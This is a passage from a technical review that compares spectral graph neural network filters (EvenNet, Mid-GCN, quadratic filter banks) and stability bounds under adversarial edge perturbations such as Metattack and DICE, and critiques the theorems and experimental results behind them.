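| Homophily | One-hop change | Two-hop probability | Two-hop change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.58 to 0.51 | 0.07 |
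| 0.90 to 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 to 0.68 | 0.14 |

If homophily goes from h₁ to h₂, the two-hop change is 2(h₁ + h₂ − 1) times the one-hop change. The two-hop change is smaller in magnitude only if the average of h₁ and h₂ lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Even hops are therefore not safer in general. They are more stable near a homophily of one half, where the second hop carries little information about the class anyway, and less stable on a strongly homophilic graph under a light attack.

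More classes make the condition stricter, because an enemy's enemy may belong to a third camp. With C classes of equal size, Lei and colleagues derive

p₂ = h² + (1 − h)²/(C − 1).

Cora has seven classes. For the fall from 0.70 to 0.42, the formula gives a two-hop change of 0.27, almost as large as the one-hop change of 0.28. With seven classes, the second hop is more stable only if the average of the homophily before and after the fall is below 4/7, or 0.57, and Lei and colleagues give 0.81 for the clean graph. A weaker statement holds for any number of classes: after an even number of steps, a walk is at least as likely to be in its original class as in any other particular class.

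Lei and colleagues measured the values 0.70 and 0.42 after Metattack had changed 20% of the edges in Cora. Homophily was 0.42 in the training part of the graph and 0.70 in the test part, so a model learns from the less homophilous part and makes predictions on the other. They measured this gap on three networks for two poisoning attacks, Metattack and MinMax, which both use a GCN as their surrogate. The third network, ACM, has 3,025 nodes in three classes.

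| Attack | Network | One-hop gap | Two-hop gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | Cora | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Metattack | Citeseer | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Metattack | ACM | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| MinMax | Cora | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| MinMax | Citeseer | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| MinMax | ACM | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The two-hop gap is smaller in every row, but only by 10 to 16% under MinMax. Balance theory explains these numbers poorly. For Cora under Metattack, the seven-class formula predicts two-hop values of 0.51 and 0.23, but the measured values are 0.65 and 0.52. Classes along a real two-step path are evidently not independent in the way the formula assumes. The second hop is more stable under Metattack than the formula predicts, possibly because of this attack or the way papers cluster.

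### The same argument in frequencies

An even filter treats the eigenvalues λ and −λ alike, so its frequency response g is symmetric about the middle of the spectrum, with g(μ) = g(2 − μ). Lei and colleagues connect this symmetry to homophily with a theorem about graphs in which every node has the same degree. On such a graph with homophily h, the signal that is 1 in one class and −1 in the other has an average frequency of 2(1 − h), where each frequency is weighted by the square of the signal's coefficient.

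An attack that lowers homophily thus raises the average frequency of the labels, for example from 0.6 at h = 0.70 to 1.16 at h = 0.42. A filter trained on low-frequency labels may then suppress the label signal or reverse its sign. But an even filter multiplies label signals at μ = 0.2 and μ = 1.8 by the same factor.

Lei and colleagues measure performance by the spectral regression loss, which is the squared difference between the filtered features and the labels after both are scaled to the same length. Their third theorem states that this loss differs less between a homophilic and a heterophilic graph when the filter is even than when it is unrestricted. They also show that a filter can have equal losses on a ring of nodes where all neighbours agree and one where all neighbours disagree only if g(0) = g(2). Both losses may still be large, because the condition concerns only whether they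 are equal.

### What removing odd hops adds in experiments

The first experiment tests this directly. Lei and colleagues generated random graphs with 3,000 nodes in two classes, trained each model on one graph and tested it on another. In one setting the training graph had a homophily of 0.92, and the test graph had either the same value or 0.08. These were the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Test homophily 0.92 | Test homophily 0.08 |
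|---|---|---|
| Features only | 57.92 | 57.24 |
| GCN | 75.24 | 60.31 |
| GPRGNN | 95.93 | 53.52 |
| EvenNet | 95.29 | 94.59 |

GPRGNN is slightly more accurate than EvenNet when homophily stays the same, but its accuracy collapses when homophily reverses, while EvenNet's barely changes. Lei and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the odd powers but penalised their coefficients during training. It reached 95.44% and 93.90% accuracy, so the odd powers are responsible for the collapse.

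The test is also as favourable to EvenNet as possible. The two-hop probability is 0.85 for both 0.92 and 0.08, since exchanging h and 1 − h doesn't change the formula. Few attacks mirror a graph in this way. Metattack and MinMax lower homophily in one part of the graph and leave the rest mostly homophilic, and their results look different. With 20% of the edges changed, the accuracies were:

| Attack and network | Features only | GCN | Pro-GNN | GPRGNN | EvenNet |
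|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, Cora | 58.60 | 63.76 | 75.25 | 76.27 | 77.74 |
| Metattack, Citeseer | 62.93 | 61.98 | 68.15 | 69.63 | 71.03 |
| Metattack, ACM | 85.74 | 68.29 | 83.99 | 88.79 | 89.78 |
| MinMax, Cora | 59.81 | 69.21 | 77.91 | 77.18 | 78.40 |
| MinMax, Citeseer | 63.72 | 68.02 | 72.26 | 72.81 | 73.51 |
| MinMax, ACM | 85.66 | 69.37 | 73.51 | 88.24 | 89.80 |

EvenNet comes first in every row, ahead of several dedicated defences. On Cora under Metattack, it beats the GCN by 14.0 points, but GPRGNN, which uses all hops, also beats the GCN by 12.5. Removing the odd hops therefore adds 1.5 points there, and between 0.7 and 1.6 in the other rows. This gain is consistent, but most of the robustness comes from what EvenNet and GPRGNN have in common. Both can learn their frequency response, reach up to ten hops, and pass a node's own features directly to the output through the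 k = 0 term. On ACM, that last property may explain nearly all of the advantage over the GCN, since a network that ignores the edges scores 85.7% and a GCN only 68.3%.

Removing odd hops matters more under evasion. Lei and colleagues trained the models on clean graphs and then lowered the homophily with DICE. With changes equal to 40% of ACM's edges, GPRGNN's accuracy fell to 79.3%, while EvenNet's stayed at 89.2%. At 120%, GPRGNN reached 63.4% and EvenNet 88.7%. The coefficients can't adapt to the changed graph, so a change in homophily does the most harm to a filter that depends on it. However, these budgets are far too large for an attack that has to go unnoticed.

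EvenNet's advantage disappears if the attack doesn't create a gap in homophily. When Lei and colleagues added and deleted random edges throughout Cora before training, GPRGNN scored 82.6% and EvenNet 82.4% at a budget of 20%, and 76.7% and 76.0% at 60%. On clean graphs, EvenNet's accuracy was 1.1 points lower than GPRGNN's on Cora, 1.5 on Citeseer and 2.1 on Squirrel.

### Mid-GCN and the filter I − Â²

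*Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared the eigenvalues of Cora and Citeseer before and after Metattack and found that those in the middle of the spectrum moved least. The evidence from GCN-SVD suggests the opposite for Nettack, which mostly changed the small singular values of A, and these correspond roughly to the middle of the spectrum. Both observations can be correct because the attacks and the matrices differ.

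To keep the middle, Huang and colleagues multiply a high-pass filter by a low-pass one:

(I − Â)(I + Â) = I − Â².

The filter's response is μ(2 − μ), a parabola that is 0 at both ends of the spectrum and 1 in the middle. On the path of three nodes, the filter deletes the low and high components of a signal and leaves the middle one unchanged. At each node, it takes the node's own value and subtracts what arrives after two propagation steps.

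Two theorems are supposed to show that this filter is robust. The first concerns the distance D between the features of two connected nodes u and v. Write a = 1/√(dᵤdᵥ) for the weight of their edge, and s for the sum of 1/dₜ over all their common neighbours t. Counting only what the two nodes pass to each other, Huang and colleagues obtain these distances after filtering:

| Filter | Distance after filtering |
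|---|---|
| I + Â (low-pass) | (1 − a)D |
| I − Â (high-pass) | (1 + a)D |
| I − Â² (mid-pass) | (1 + as)D |

An attack changes the degrees and therefore a. The mid-pass distance changes least because s is usually below 1, and is 0 if the nodes have no common neighbour. The calculation leaves out every other neighbour, including the one the attacker has just added, so it misses the main effect of an attack. It also doesn't show that the middle frequencies are safer. The filter Â², without the identity matrix, removes those frequencies, yet its distance of asD changes at the same rate as the mid-pass distance.

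In a supporting experiment, Huang and colleagues measured the average distance between connected nodes before and after Metattack with a budget of 25%. On Cora, the distance for nodes with more than ten neighbours changed by 5.4% in a GCN and 2.7% in Mid-GCN. On Citeseer, it changed by 3.9% and 2.4%. Most nodes in both datasets have far fewer neighbours.

### An average that is always zero

For their second theorem, Huang and colleagues take GF-Attack's first-order formula for the change in an eigenvalue and average it over the graph's edges. They conclude that the average change is always smaller in size for middle frequencies than for low or high ones.

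The correct average is zero for every eigenvalue. If the weight of every edge increases by 1%, every degree also increases by 1%, so the normalised matrix Â and its eigenvalues do not change. The first-order effects of the individual edges must therefore cancel. The proof's average is nonzero because one of its equations has Â where it should have A.

A similar claim does hold for added edges. In a large graph of N nodes that all have degree d, joining a random pair of unconnected nodes changes an eigenvalue λ by about −2λ/(Nd) on average, except for the lowest frequency, which never moves. Random additions pull the spectrum towards its middle, and eigenvalues already there move least. This gives Huang and colleagues some support, since Metattack mostly adds edges, but attackers don't choose edges at random. Turning the four-node path into a ring, for example, moved only its two inner eigenvalues,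 so an added edge can affect the interior of the spectrum more than its ends.

### The tuned filter often passes low frequencies

Mid-GCN performs well in experiments, regardless of the merits of its theorems. Under Metattack with a budget of 20%, it classified 76.6% of the test nodes in Cora correctly, compared with 59.6% for a GCN and 73.3% for Pro-GNN. With a budget of 25% on Cora-ML, Mid-GCN reached 67.2% and the GCN 48.8%. On the attacked GitHub network, Mid-GCN's accuracy was 7.5 to 9.1 points higher than the GCN's, depending on the budget, but the attack lowered each model's accuracy by less than one point, so this lead is not evidence of greater robustness.

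These scores don't belong to the filter I − Â². The model contains an adjustable number α between 0 and 2, and each layer applies

(αI − Â)(I + Â),

with the response (α − λ)(1 + λ). This is the mid-pass filter only for α = 1. Huang and colleagues chose α separately for each dataset and never chose 1. The factors for the values they used are:

| α | Datasets | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
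| 1 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | Citeseer, GitHub | −0.9 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Cora | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Cora-ML, Polblogs | −1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Film | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The minus signs do not matter on their own, because the weight matrix that follows can reverse them. On Cora, the filter passes the lowest frequency twice as strongly as the middle one and blocks a band around μ = 0.5. On Cora-ML and Polblogs, it passes the lowest frequency eight times as strongly as the middle one.

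Huang and colleagues describe the filter as high-pass when α approaches 0. At α = 0 the filter is −(Â + Â²), which multiplies the lowest, middle and highest frequencies on the path by −2, 0 and 0. Their description is right only if −2 counts as less than 0, because apart from its sign this is a low-pass filter. In their sensitivity test, accuracy on Cora and Citeseer under a 10% Metattack stayed about the same for all α from 0 to 0.7. They conclude that middle and high frequencies are critical for the defence, but the model did equally well at α = 0, where the filter blocks the exact middle and the highest frequency.

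### The convex-concave quadratic filter

*Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (Yan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds the idea that middle frequencies are robust into a larger model. Each layer has three channels with quadratic filters for low, middle and high frequencies, and a fourth that passes the features unchanged. A small network called a gate sets the weight of each channel for every node. The low- and high-frequency filters each come in a convex version, whose curve bends upwards, and a concave version, whose curve bends downwards. Two learned numbers set the position and height of the curves. For one setting, the middle channel is μ(2 − μ), Mid-GCN's original filter.

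Yan and colleagues argue that such a filter cancels the effect of an adversarial edge. The argument concerns a new edge between a target u and an existing node v, and it does not cover attackers who add new nodes. In a filter that applies Â once, v contributes

xᵥ/√(dᵤdᵥ)

to the target. In I − Â², the new edge contributes what arrives at u from v's neighbours. If these neighbours have nearly the same features as v and nearly the same degree, their joint contribution to Â² is also about xᵥ/√(dᵤdᵥ). Yan and colleagues conclude that the second-order term neutralises the first-order pollution, with an error that vanishes as v's neighbours become identical to v.

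The two amounts would cancel in Â − Â², but I − Â² has no first-order term, so the adversarial contribution remains, with a minus sign. Suppose every node involved has degree 4 after the attack, the target has the value 0, and v and its three other neighbours have the value 1. The new edge adds 0.25 to the target's value under Â. Under I − Â² it subtracts 0.19, because three of v's four neighbours contribute 1/16 each. The fourth neighbour is the target itself, so the condition that all of v's neighbours resemble v can hold exactly only if the target does too, and then the attack would have little effect.

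A filter like Â − Â² has a different problem because it doesn't distinguish false edges from true ones. In a homophilic network, genuine neighbours also have neighbours that resemble them, so the filter would cancel their contributions along with the adversarial one.

In experiments, the model was robust to DICE. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, an attack with a 10% budget lowered its accuracy from 85.5% to 77.6%. A GCN fell from 82.0% to 60.6%, and BernNet, which learns a higher-order polynomial filter, fell from 83.8% to 71.9%. On Pubmed with a 20% budget, the model still classified 85.6% of nodes correctly, while the GCN dropped to 67.4%. The WikiCS test did not include EvenNet or Mid-GCN.

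These results are hard to attribute to the middle channel, because Yan and colleagues tested the effect of removing each channel only on clean graphs. On WikiCS, removing the low-frequency channel reduced accuracy by 3.3%, while removing any other reduced it by 1.2 to 1.6%. The gate also gave its largest weights on that dataset to the low-frequency channel and the unchanged features. A model that can rely on a node's own features when its neighbourhood looks unreliable has an obvious defence against false edges, whatever the shape of its other filters.

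### Parity does not choose the band

EvenNet's designers call their model a band-reject filter, one that keeps the low and high frequencies and suppresses the middle. Mid-GCN's designers want the reverse. Both descriptions fit even filters:

| Filter | Response | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Â² | λ² | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I − Â² | 1 − λ² | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two responses add up to 1 at every frequency, so each filter passes what the other removes, and neither contains an odd power. EvenNet can learn either one. With K = 2 and the coefficients 1 and −1, it becomes I − Â². Training starts from positive coefficients, which make the response lowest at the middle frequencies, but the coefficients can become negative. EvenNet therefore starts as a band-reject filter, but its design guarantees only that the response is symmetric about the middle frequency.

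The symmetry argument can't settle which band is safer either. Huang and colleagues correctly point out that their filter, I − Â², also satisfies Lei and colleagues' condition for equal losses on the two rings, g(0) = g(2), since both values are 0. But on each ring the labels lie entirely at one end of the spectrum, so the filter deletes them, and the losses are equal because it fails completely on both graphs.

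Even the distance by which an attack moves the output is the same for both filters. The identity matrix doesn't depend on the edges, so replacing Â with the attacked matrix Â′ changes I − Â² by

(I − Â′²) − (I − Â²) = −(Â′² − Â²).

Changing any set of edges moves the outputs of the two filters equally far in opposite directions, whatever the signal. For example, when the path becomes a triangle, the two outputs for a spike at node 1 each move by 0.35. If one filter is more robust in practice, the cause must be how the change compares with the useful signal or how training responds to the change.

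Which filter is more stable may depend on where the labels lie in the spectrum. With two classes and the same homophily h at every node of a regular graph, the label signal is an eigenvector of Â with eigenvalue λ = 2h − 1. When h falls from 0.70 to 0.42, the factor that Â² applies to the labels falls from 0.16 to 0.03, so the filter loses most of the label signal it still passed. The factor for I − Â² changes relatively little, from 0.84 to 0.97. This favours I − Â² on graphs that are already close to neutral. When h falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the factor for Â² falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and the factor for I − Â² rises from 0.36 to 0.64, so neither filter is stable. I − Â² also passes all the noise in the middle of the spectrum, which Â² would remove.

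### Why the published results can't decide

Lei and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both tested Metattack with a 20% budget on Cora and Citeseer. Since they shared several baselines, their accuracies can be set side by side:

| Model | Cora: EvenNet paper | Cora: Mid-GCN paper | Citeseer: EvenNet paper | Citeseer: Mid-GCN paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 63.8 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| GCN-SVD | 64.8 | 58.9 | 65.0 | 58.6 |
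| Pro-GNN | 75.3 | 73.3 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| GPRGNN | 76.3 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 63.1 |
| EvenNet | 77.7 | – | 71.0 | – |
| Mid-GCN | – | 76.6 | – | 71.5 |

On Citeseer, GCN has the same accuracy in both papers, and EvenNet and Mid-GCN are half a point apart. On Cora, Mid-GCN is 1.2 points lower than EvenNet, but most of the competing methods also score lower in Mid-GCN's paper than in EvenNet's, by 2 to 6 points. These results give no reason to prefer either band.

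The GPRGNN results are more troubling because the same model under the same attack scores 14.5 points higher in one paper than in the other, ten times the difference between GPRGNN and EvenNet. Lei and colleagues tuned the starting coefficients of GPRGNN in the same way as those of EvenNet, while Huang and colleagues list the settings they tuned for most baselines but none for GPRGNN. If tuning explains the difference, it affects the score far more than using only even hops does. The difference also affects how to interpret Mid-GCN's success. Mid-GCN appears to owe its robustness to its choice of band when compared with the weaker GPRGNN, but it has hardly any lead over the stronger one.

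The architectures differ in more than their filters:

| | EvenNet | Mid-GCN | Quadratic filter bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Learned, even powers only | Fixed after choosing α | Four channels, mixed per node |
| Reach | Up to 10 hops | 2 hops per layer | 2 hops per layer |
| Own features | Term for k = 0 | Term αI | Separate channel |
| Attacks on edges | Metattack, MinMax, DICE | Metattack, Nettack | DICE |
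| Main attacked graphs | Cora, Citeseer, ACM | Cora, Citeseer, GitHub | WikiCS, Pubmed |

All three models give a node's own features a direct route to the output, separate from the average over its neighbours. A standard GCN has only the self-loop, whose weight depends on the node's degree. The direct route could explain the results at least as well as hop parity or frequency. A difference in homophily could too, since the attacks in all three studies lower homophily.

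### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would put several fixed filters into one architecture, with the same feature network, tuning budget and attacked graphs. Six filters are enough:

| Filter | Powers of Â | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Â | Odd | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Â² | Even | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I + Â² | Even | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| I − Â² | Even | 0 | 1 | 0 |
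| (I − Â²)(I + ½Â) | Odd and even | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing Â with Â² tests the effect of parity, because both filters remove the middle frequencies and pass the two ends of the spectrum at full strength. Comparing the last two filters tests it again, this time with filters that pass the middle frequencies. If even hops are safer, the even filter should be more robust in both comparisons, at least when the attack creates a gap in homophily.

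Comparing I + Â² with I − Â² tests the effect of the frequency band. Both filters have the same parity and reach, and both include the node's own features with weight 1. They differ only in the sign of the second hop, so I + Â² favours the ends of the spectrum and I − Â² favours the middle. Comparing Â² with I + Â² tests the effect of including a node's own features directly, and the filter I shows how well the model does with those features alone, without any edges.

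Repeating the comparison with Mid-GCN's layers in place of EvenNet's would show how much the rest of the architecture contributes. The comparison should also test each filter against attacks computed for it, because Metattack optimises its changes for a linearised GCN and may be poorly suited to attacking I − Â². Evasion and poisoning need separate runs. For a fixed input, an attack moves the outputs of Â², I + Â² and I − Â² equally far, so if their accuracies differ under evasion, the size of that movement can't fully explain the difference.

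## The view that the slope of the filter decides

The response curves of Â², I + Â² and I − Â² differ only by a constant or a sign, so these filters are equally steep at every frequency, although they favour different ones. According to stability theory, a small change in the graph changes a filter's output little if the frequency response is not steep, whichever frequencies the filter passes.

### Why steepness matters

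The response h is a fixed function, and the graph only determines the eigenvalues at which the filter uses it. If an attack moves an eigenvalue from 0.50 to 0.55, the factor changes from h(0.50) to h(0.55), and the steeper the curve, the larger this change can be. A filter is Lipschitz with constant C if

|h(a) − h(b)| ≤ C|a − b| for all a and b,

so C is the steepest slope of the curve.

An attack also changes the eigenvectors, but the same constant covers them. Let G be the graph matrix before the attack, with eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues μᵢ, and let G′ be the matrix after it, with eigenvectors wⱼ and eigenvalues μⱼ′. Then

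uᵢᵀ(G − G′)wⱼ = (μᵢ − μⱼ′) uᵢᵀwⱼ,

uᵢᵀ(h(G) − h(G′))wⱼ = (h(μᵢ) − h(μⱼ′)) uᵢᵀwⱼ.

The second number is at most C times as large as the first. Squaring both and adding over all pairs gives

‖h(G) − h(G′)‖_F ≤ C‖G − G′‖_F,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This bound holds for any change to the graph, large or small, and for any number of nodes.

The table below lists the constants on the normalised Laplacian for some of the filters from earlier sections. The last column gives the largest value of |μh′(μ)|, where h′ is the filter's slope. This value matters for a second type of bound.

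| Filter | Response | Steepest slope | Largest μ times slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (I + Â)/2, low-pass | 1 − μ/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (I − Â)/2, high-pass | μ/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Â | 1 − μ | 1 | 2 |
| Â² | (1 − μ)² | 2 | 4 |
| I − Â² | μ(2 − μ) | 2 | 4 |
| Exact denoiser of NT and Maehara | 1/(1 + μ) | 1 | 1/4 |

The first two filters pass opposite ends of the spectrum but have the same constants. The slope view therefore conflicts with the claim that low frequencies are inherently safer.

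Multiplying any filter by 0.1 reduces its slope to a tenth, but the classifier's weights can then grow tenfold and restore the original scores. A comparison of slopes is therefore informative only if it also accounts for the weights.

### The bound for absolute perturbations

The best-known bounds come from Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*. They allow G to be any symmetric graph matrix and treat two graphs as equal if they differ only in the numbering of their nodes. They therefore renumber the nodes of the attacked graph to make it as similar as possible to the clean one. The remaining difference, E = G − G′, is the absolute perturbation. Its size ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch a signal. If ‖E‖ is at most ε and the filter is Lipschitz with constant C, then

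‖h(G) − h(G′)‖ ≤ C(1 + δ√N)ε + O(ε²).

N is the number of nodes, and O(ε²) is a remainder that is negligible only for small ε. The number δ measures how much the eigenvectors of E differ from those of G. It equals (‖U − V‖ + 1)² − 1, where U and V are the matrices of these eigenvectors. It is 0 if E and G have the same eigenvectors and is at most 8. The filter's designer can choose C, but δ depends on the perturbation.

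On a graph as large as Cora, the factor 1 + δ√N can reach 417. Gama and colleagues also assume that the response stays between −1 and 1, so two filters can never differ by more than 2. In the worst case, the bound therefore gives no information once ε is above 0.005/C. The Frobenius bound above avoids both the factor √N and the remainder, but it measures the perturbation by a larger norm.

The distance is also unsuitable for attacks on particular nodes, because it allows the nodes to be renumbered. Like SPAC's spectral distance, it is zero when two papers on different topics exchange all their citations. Gama and colleagues designed the theory for errors in estimating a graph and for graphs that change over time, and they explicitly exclude crafted attacks.

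### Relative perturbations and flat high frequencies

An absolute perturbation can change a weak edge as much as a strong one. Gama and colleagues consider it more sensible to tie the change to the local edge weights, and define a relative perturbation by

G′ = G + EG + GE,

again after the best renumbering. The simplest example increases every edge weight by 1%, which multiplies every eigenvalue by 1.01. An eigenvalue of 1 moves to 1.01, but an eigenvalue of 100 moves to 101. In general, the response at μ changes by about εμh′(μ). To keep this change small at all frequencies, the slope has to shrink as μ grows.

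A filter is integral Lipschitz with constant C if

|h(a) − h(b)| ≤ C|a − b| / (|a + b|/2) for all a and b,

which implies |μh′(μ)| ≤ C. The curve can be very steep near μ = 0 but has to flatten at large eigenvalues. For a Laplacian, these are the high frequencies. For such filters, the bound is

‖h(G) − h(G′)‖ ≤ 2C(1 + δ√N)ε + O(ε²),

where ε is now the size of the relative perturbation. If all edges grow or shrink by nearly the same proportion, E is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the bound simplifies to 2Cε plus the remainder.

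This stability limits a filter's discrimination, its ability to distinguish similar frequencies. The definition allows the factors at μ = 1 and μ = 2 to differ by up to 0.67C, but those at μ = 100 and μ = 101 by only 0.01C. A filter that passes one of two neighbouring high frequencies and blocks the other needs a steep curve between them. When all weights grow by 1%, the frequency it should pass moves out of the narrow band that the filter lets through. Gama and colleagues conclude that a linear filter can't be both stable and discriminative at high frequencies.

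This argument depends on eigenvalues that can become large, so it mostly doesn't apply to the normalised matrices in GCN and related models. Increasing all edge weights by 1%, for example, leaves Â unchanged. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian also never exceed 2, so a Lipschitz filter with constant C is integral Lipschitz with a constant of at most 2C, without having to flatten anywhere.

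Adding an edge to a connected graph is not even a relative perturbation of the normalised Laplacian L. The lowest-frequency eigenvector u₀ satisfies Lu₀ = 0, so u₀ᵀ(EL + LE)u₀ = 0 for every matrix E. If the new Laplacian were L + EL + LE, u₀ would therefore be its lowest-frequency eigenvector too. But the entries of this eigenvector are proportional to the square roots of the node degrees, and a new edge changes the degrees of two nodes. So no E can produce the new Laplacian, however the nodes are renumbered.

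With the plain Laplacian, a suitable E exists but may not be small. For example, turning a three-node path into a triangle is a relative perturbation of size 1, and at that size the neglected terms can be as large as the bound.

### How nonlinearities are said to recover the detail

Gama and colleagues argue that a neural network can avoid this trade-off. A nonlinearity such as ReLU spreads a high-frequency signal over the whole spectrum. The next layer can then distinguish the parts that are now at low frequencies, where steep filters are stable.

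For example, on a path of three nodes, the highest-frequency eigenvector of Â is u₂ = (0.5, −0.71, 0.5). ReLU turns it into (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is half of u₀ plus half of u₂, so a low-pass filter can now detect that a signal was there. But ReLU turns −u₂ into (0, 0.71, 0), which contains the same amount of u₀, so the low-frequency part doesn't show whether the signal was u₂ or −u₂.

The theorem for whole networks covers stability only. If each filter changes by at most cε, the output of a network with L layers and F features per hidden layer changes by at most

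c · L · Fᴸ⁻¹ · ε,

plus a remainder. For two layers with 64 features, the factor after c is 128. Gama and colleagues support the claim about discrimination with an illustration like the one above rather than a bound.

Training does not automatically produce a flat response. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019), a shorter paper on the same theory by the same three researchers, therefore adds the largest value of |μh′(μ)| to the training loss as a penalty. If the penalty is too strong, all filter coefficients tend to zero, which they call a trivial but perfectly stable solution.

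Gama and colleagues tested such a penalty on film recommendations, where the task was to predict a user's rating of *Star Wars*. The nodes were 1,582 films, the edges joined films with similar ratings, and each user's ratings formed a graph signal. They compared a linear filter, a network with ReLU, and the same network trained with the penalty. When they perturbed the graph, the penalised network's output consistently changed the least, and by far less than the bounds allowed.

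The experiment supports the link between slope and stability, at least for non-adversarial perturbations. It does not support the claim about nonlinearities. On a scale of 1 to 5, the prediction error was 0.84 for both the linear filter and the network, and 0.83 for the penalised network, so ReLU did not visibly improve accuracy. These networks also have only one filtering layer. The layer after ReLU combines the features at a single node and can't pick out low frequencies, so the proposed mechanism could not work here.

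### Which edges change the Laplacian most

The bounds so far take the size of the perturbation as given, so they do not show which edges an attacker or defender should worry about. *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) bounds that size using properties of the changed edges. The paper keeps the numbering of the nodes fixed, because in a social network each node belongs to a particular user.

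Their first step is again a bound of the form

‖h(L) − h(L′)‖ ≤ C‖E‖, with E = L′ − L.

C is 1 for the filter 1/(1 + μ), and for a polynomial filter it depends on the coefficients and the order. The second step uses the fact that ‖E‖ is at most the largest row sum of E, where a row sum adds the absolute values of the entries in one row. The row for a node u has contributions from deleted edges, added edges, and remaining edges whose weights change because the degrees changed.

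Write d for the degree of u and m for the smallest degree among its neighbours, with d′ and m′ for the same quantities after the attack. Let r and a be the numbers of edges deleted and added at u. Finally, let α be the largest relative change in degree at u or any of its neighbours. If α is below 1 at every node, then ‖E‖ is at most the largest value, over all nodes, of

r/√(dm) + a/√(d′m′) + α/(1 − α) · (d − r)/√(dm).

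Changes between well-connected nodes have the smallest effect because the degrees are in the denominators. Changes also matter less when they are spread over the graph, because the bound depends on the most affected node. If the attacker rewires edges without changing any node's degree, α is 0 and the third term vanishes.

The role of the degrees fits the results of Ngo and colleagues, who found that attacks with a small fixed budget rarely succeeded against high-degree targets. Concentrating the changes at one node also matters, but less than the bound implies. If an attacker adds k edges of equal weight at one node, the row sum grows in proportion to k, but the norm of the new entries grows only in proportion to √k, as for any star. If the k edges instead join separate pairs of nodes, the norm of the new entries is the same as for one edge. The Frobenius norm of the new entries is the same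 in both cases. Concentration therefore increases the damage to the most sensitive signal, but not necessarily the total damage over all signals.

### How tight the edge-level bound is

In a graph where every node has degree 3, for example, adding one edge gives a largest row sum of 0.38, but the bound is 0.79. Most of the excess comes from the third term, which allows 0.50 for the reweighted edges, although they contribute only 0.13.

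Kenlay and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments. They generated graphs of 100 nodes from six random models, with smooth signals and an equal amount of noise, and changed 10% of the edges. They used the filter 1/(1 + μ) throughout. They compared four random strategies for choosing the edges, an adversarial attack by gradient ascent, and a greedy strategy that keeps the largest row sum small.

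The row sum was a useful guide to the norm, with a correlation of 0.90. The limit on the filter's change, C‖E‖, was at least 1.5 times the actual change in every experiment. The full bound was tightest for rewiring and generally loose for graphs with a few highly connected hubs.

The two non-random strategies made changes consistent with the theory. On graphs with hubs, the adversarial attack tended to choose low-degree nodes, while the greedy strategy changed edges at the hubs. On graphs where all nodes had degree 3, the attack tended to add edges next to each other, while the greedy strategy spread them out. However, it was only on graphs with very unequal degrees that the greedy strategy changed the output less than random changes did.

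The condition α < 1 excludes some of the most damaging cases. It requires that no node's degree doubles. Adding an edge to a node with one neighbour doubles its degree, so the theory's main bound does not cover this change, even though the theory identifies edges at low-degree nodes as the dangerous ones. An attacker has no reason to respect the condition, but Kenlay and colleagues discarded all runs that violated it. These violations happened most often on graphs with unequal degrees.

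### Replacing the worst case with an average

All these bounds describe the signal that the perturbation affects most, and real features may be very different from that signal. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the average change over a distribution of features.

Let D = h(G) − h(G′) be the difference between the clean and attacked filters. For a signal x, the squared change in the output is

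‖Dx‖² = Σ xᵢxⱼ(DᵀD)ᵢⱼ.

Now let Qᵢⱼ be the average product of the values at nodes i and j. Taking the average of both sides gives

average of ‖Dx‖² = Σ Qᵢⱼ(DᵀD)ᵢⱼ.

This formula is exact for any filter and any number of changed edges, so the perturbation need not be small. It depends on the features only through how their values at different nodes vary together. If the values are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance at every node, the average is that variance times the squared Frobenius norm of D. In that case the slope bound limits the average change as well as the worst one.

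The average still gives only a loose guarantee for a single signal. Zhang and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which implies that the squared change exceeds twice its average with probability at most one half.

For the plain adjacency matrix as a filter, the average splits into contributions from single edges and from pairs of edges:

Σ (Qᵤᵤ + Qᵥᵥ) + 2 Σ σᵤᵥ σᵤᵥ′ Qᵥᵥ′.

The first sum runs over all changed edges (u, v). The second runs over pairs of changed edges that connect a node u to v and v′. The sign σ is 1 for an added edge and −1 for a deleted one. Two added edges at the same node reinforce each other if they lead to nodes with similar features, while an added and a deleted edge do so if they lead to nodes with opposite features. Concentrating changes on one node can therefore increase the average damage, but only if the features at the other ends meet these conditions.

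For the plain Laplacian, Zhang and colleagues claim that two additions at the same node, or two deletions, always reinforce each other. Their argument relies on the triangle inequality for the average squared difference between two nodes, but squared distances do not satisfy that inequality. Suppose node u has the value 0, and nodes v and v′ have the values −1 and 1. Joining u to both changes the output by a squared distance of 2, rather than the 4 expected if the two edges did not interact. The additions partly cancel because they change the output at u by equal and opposite amounts.

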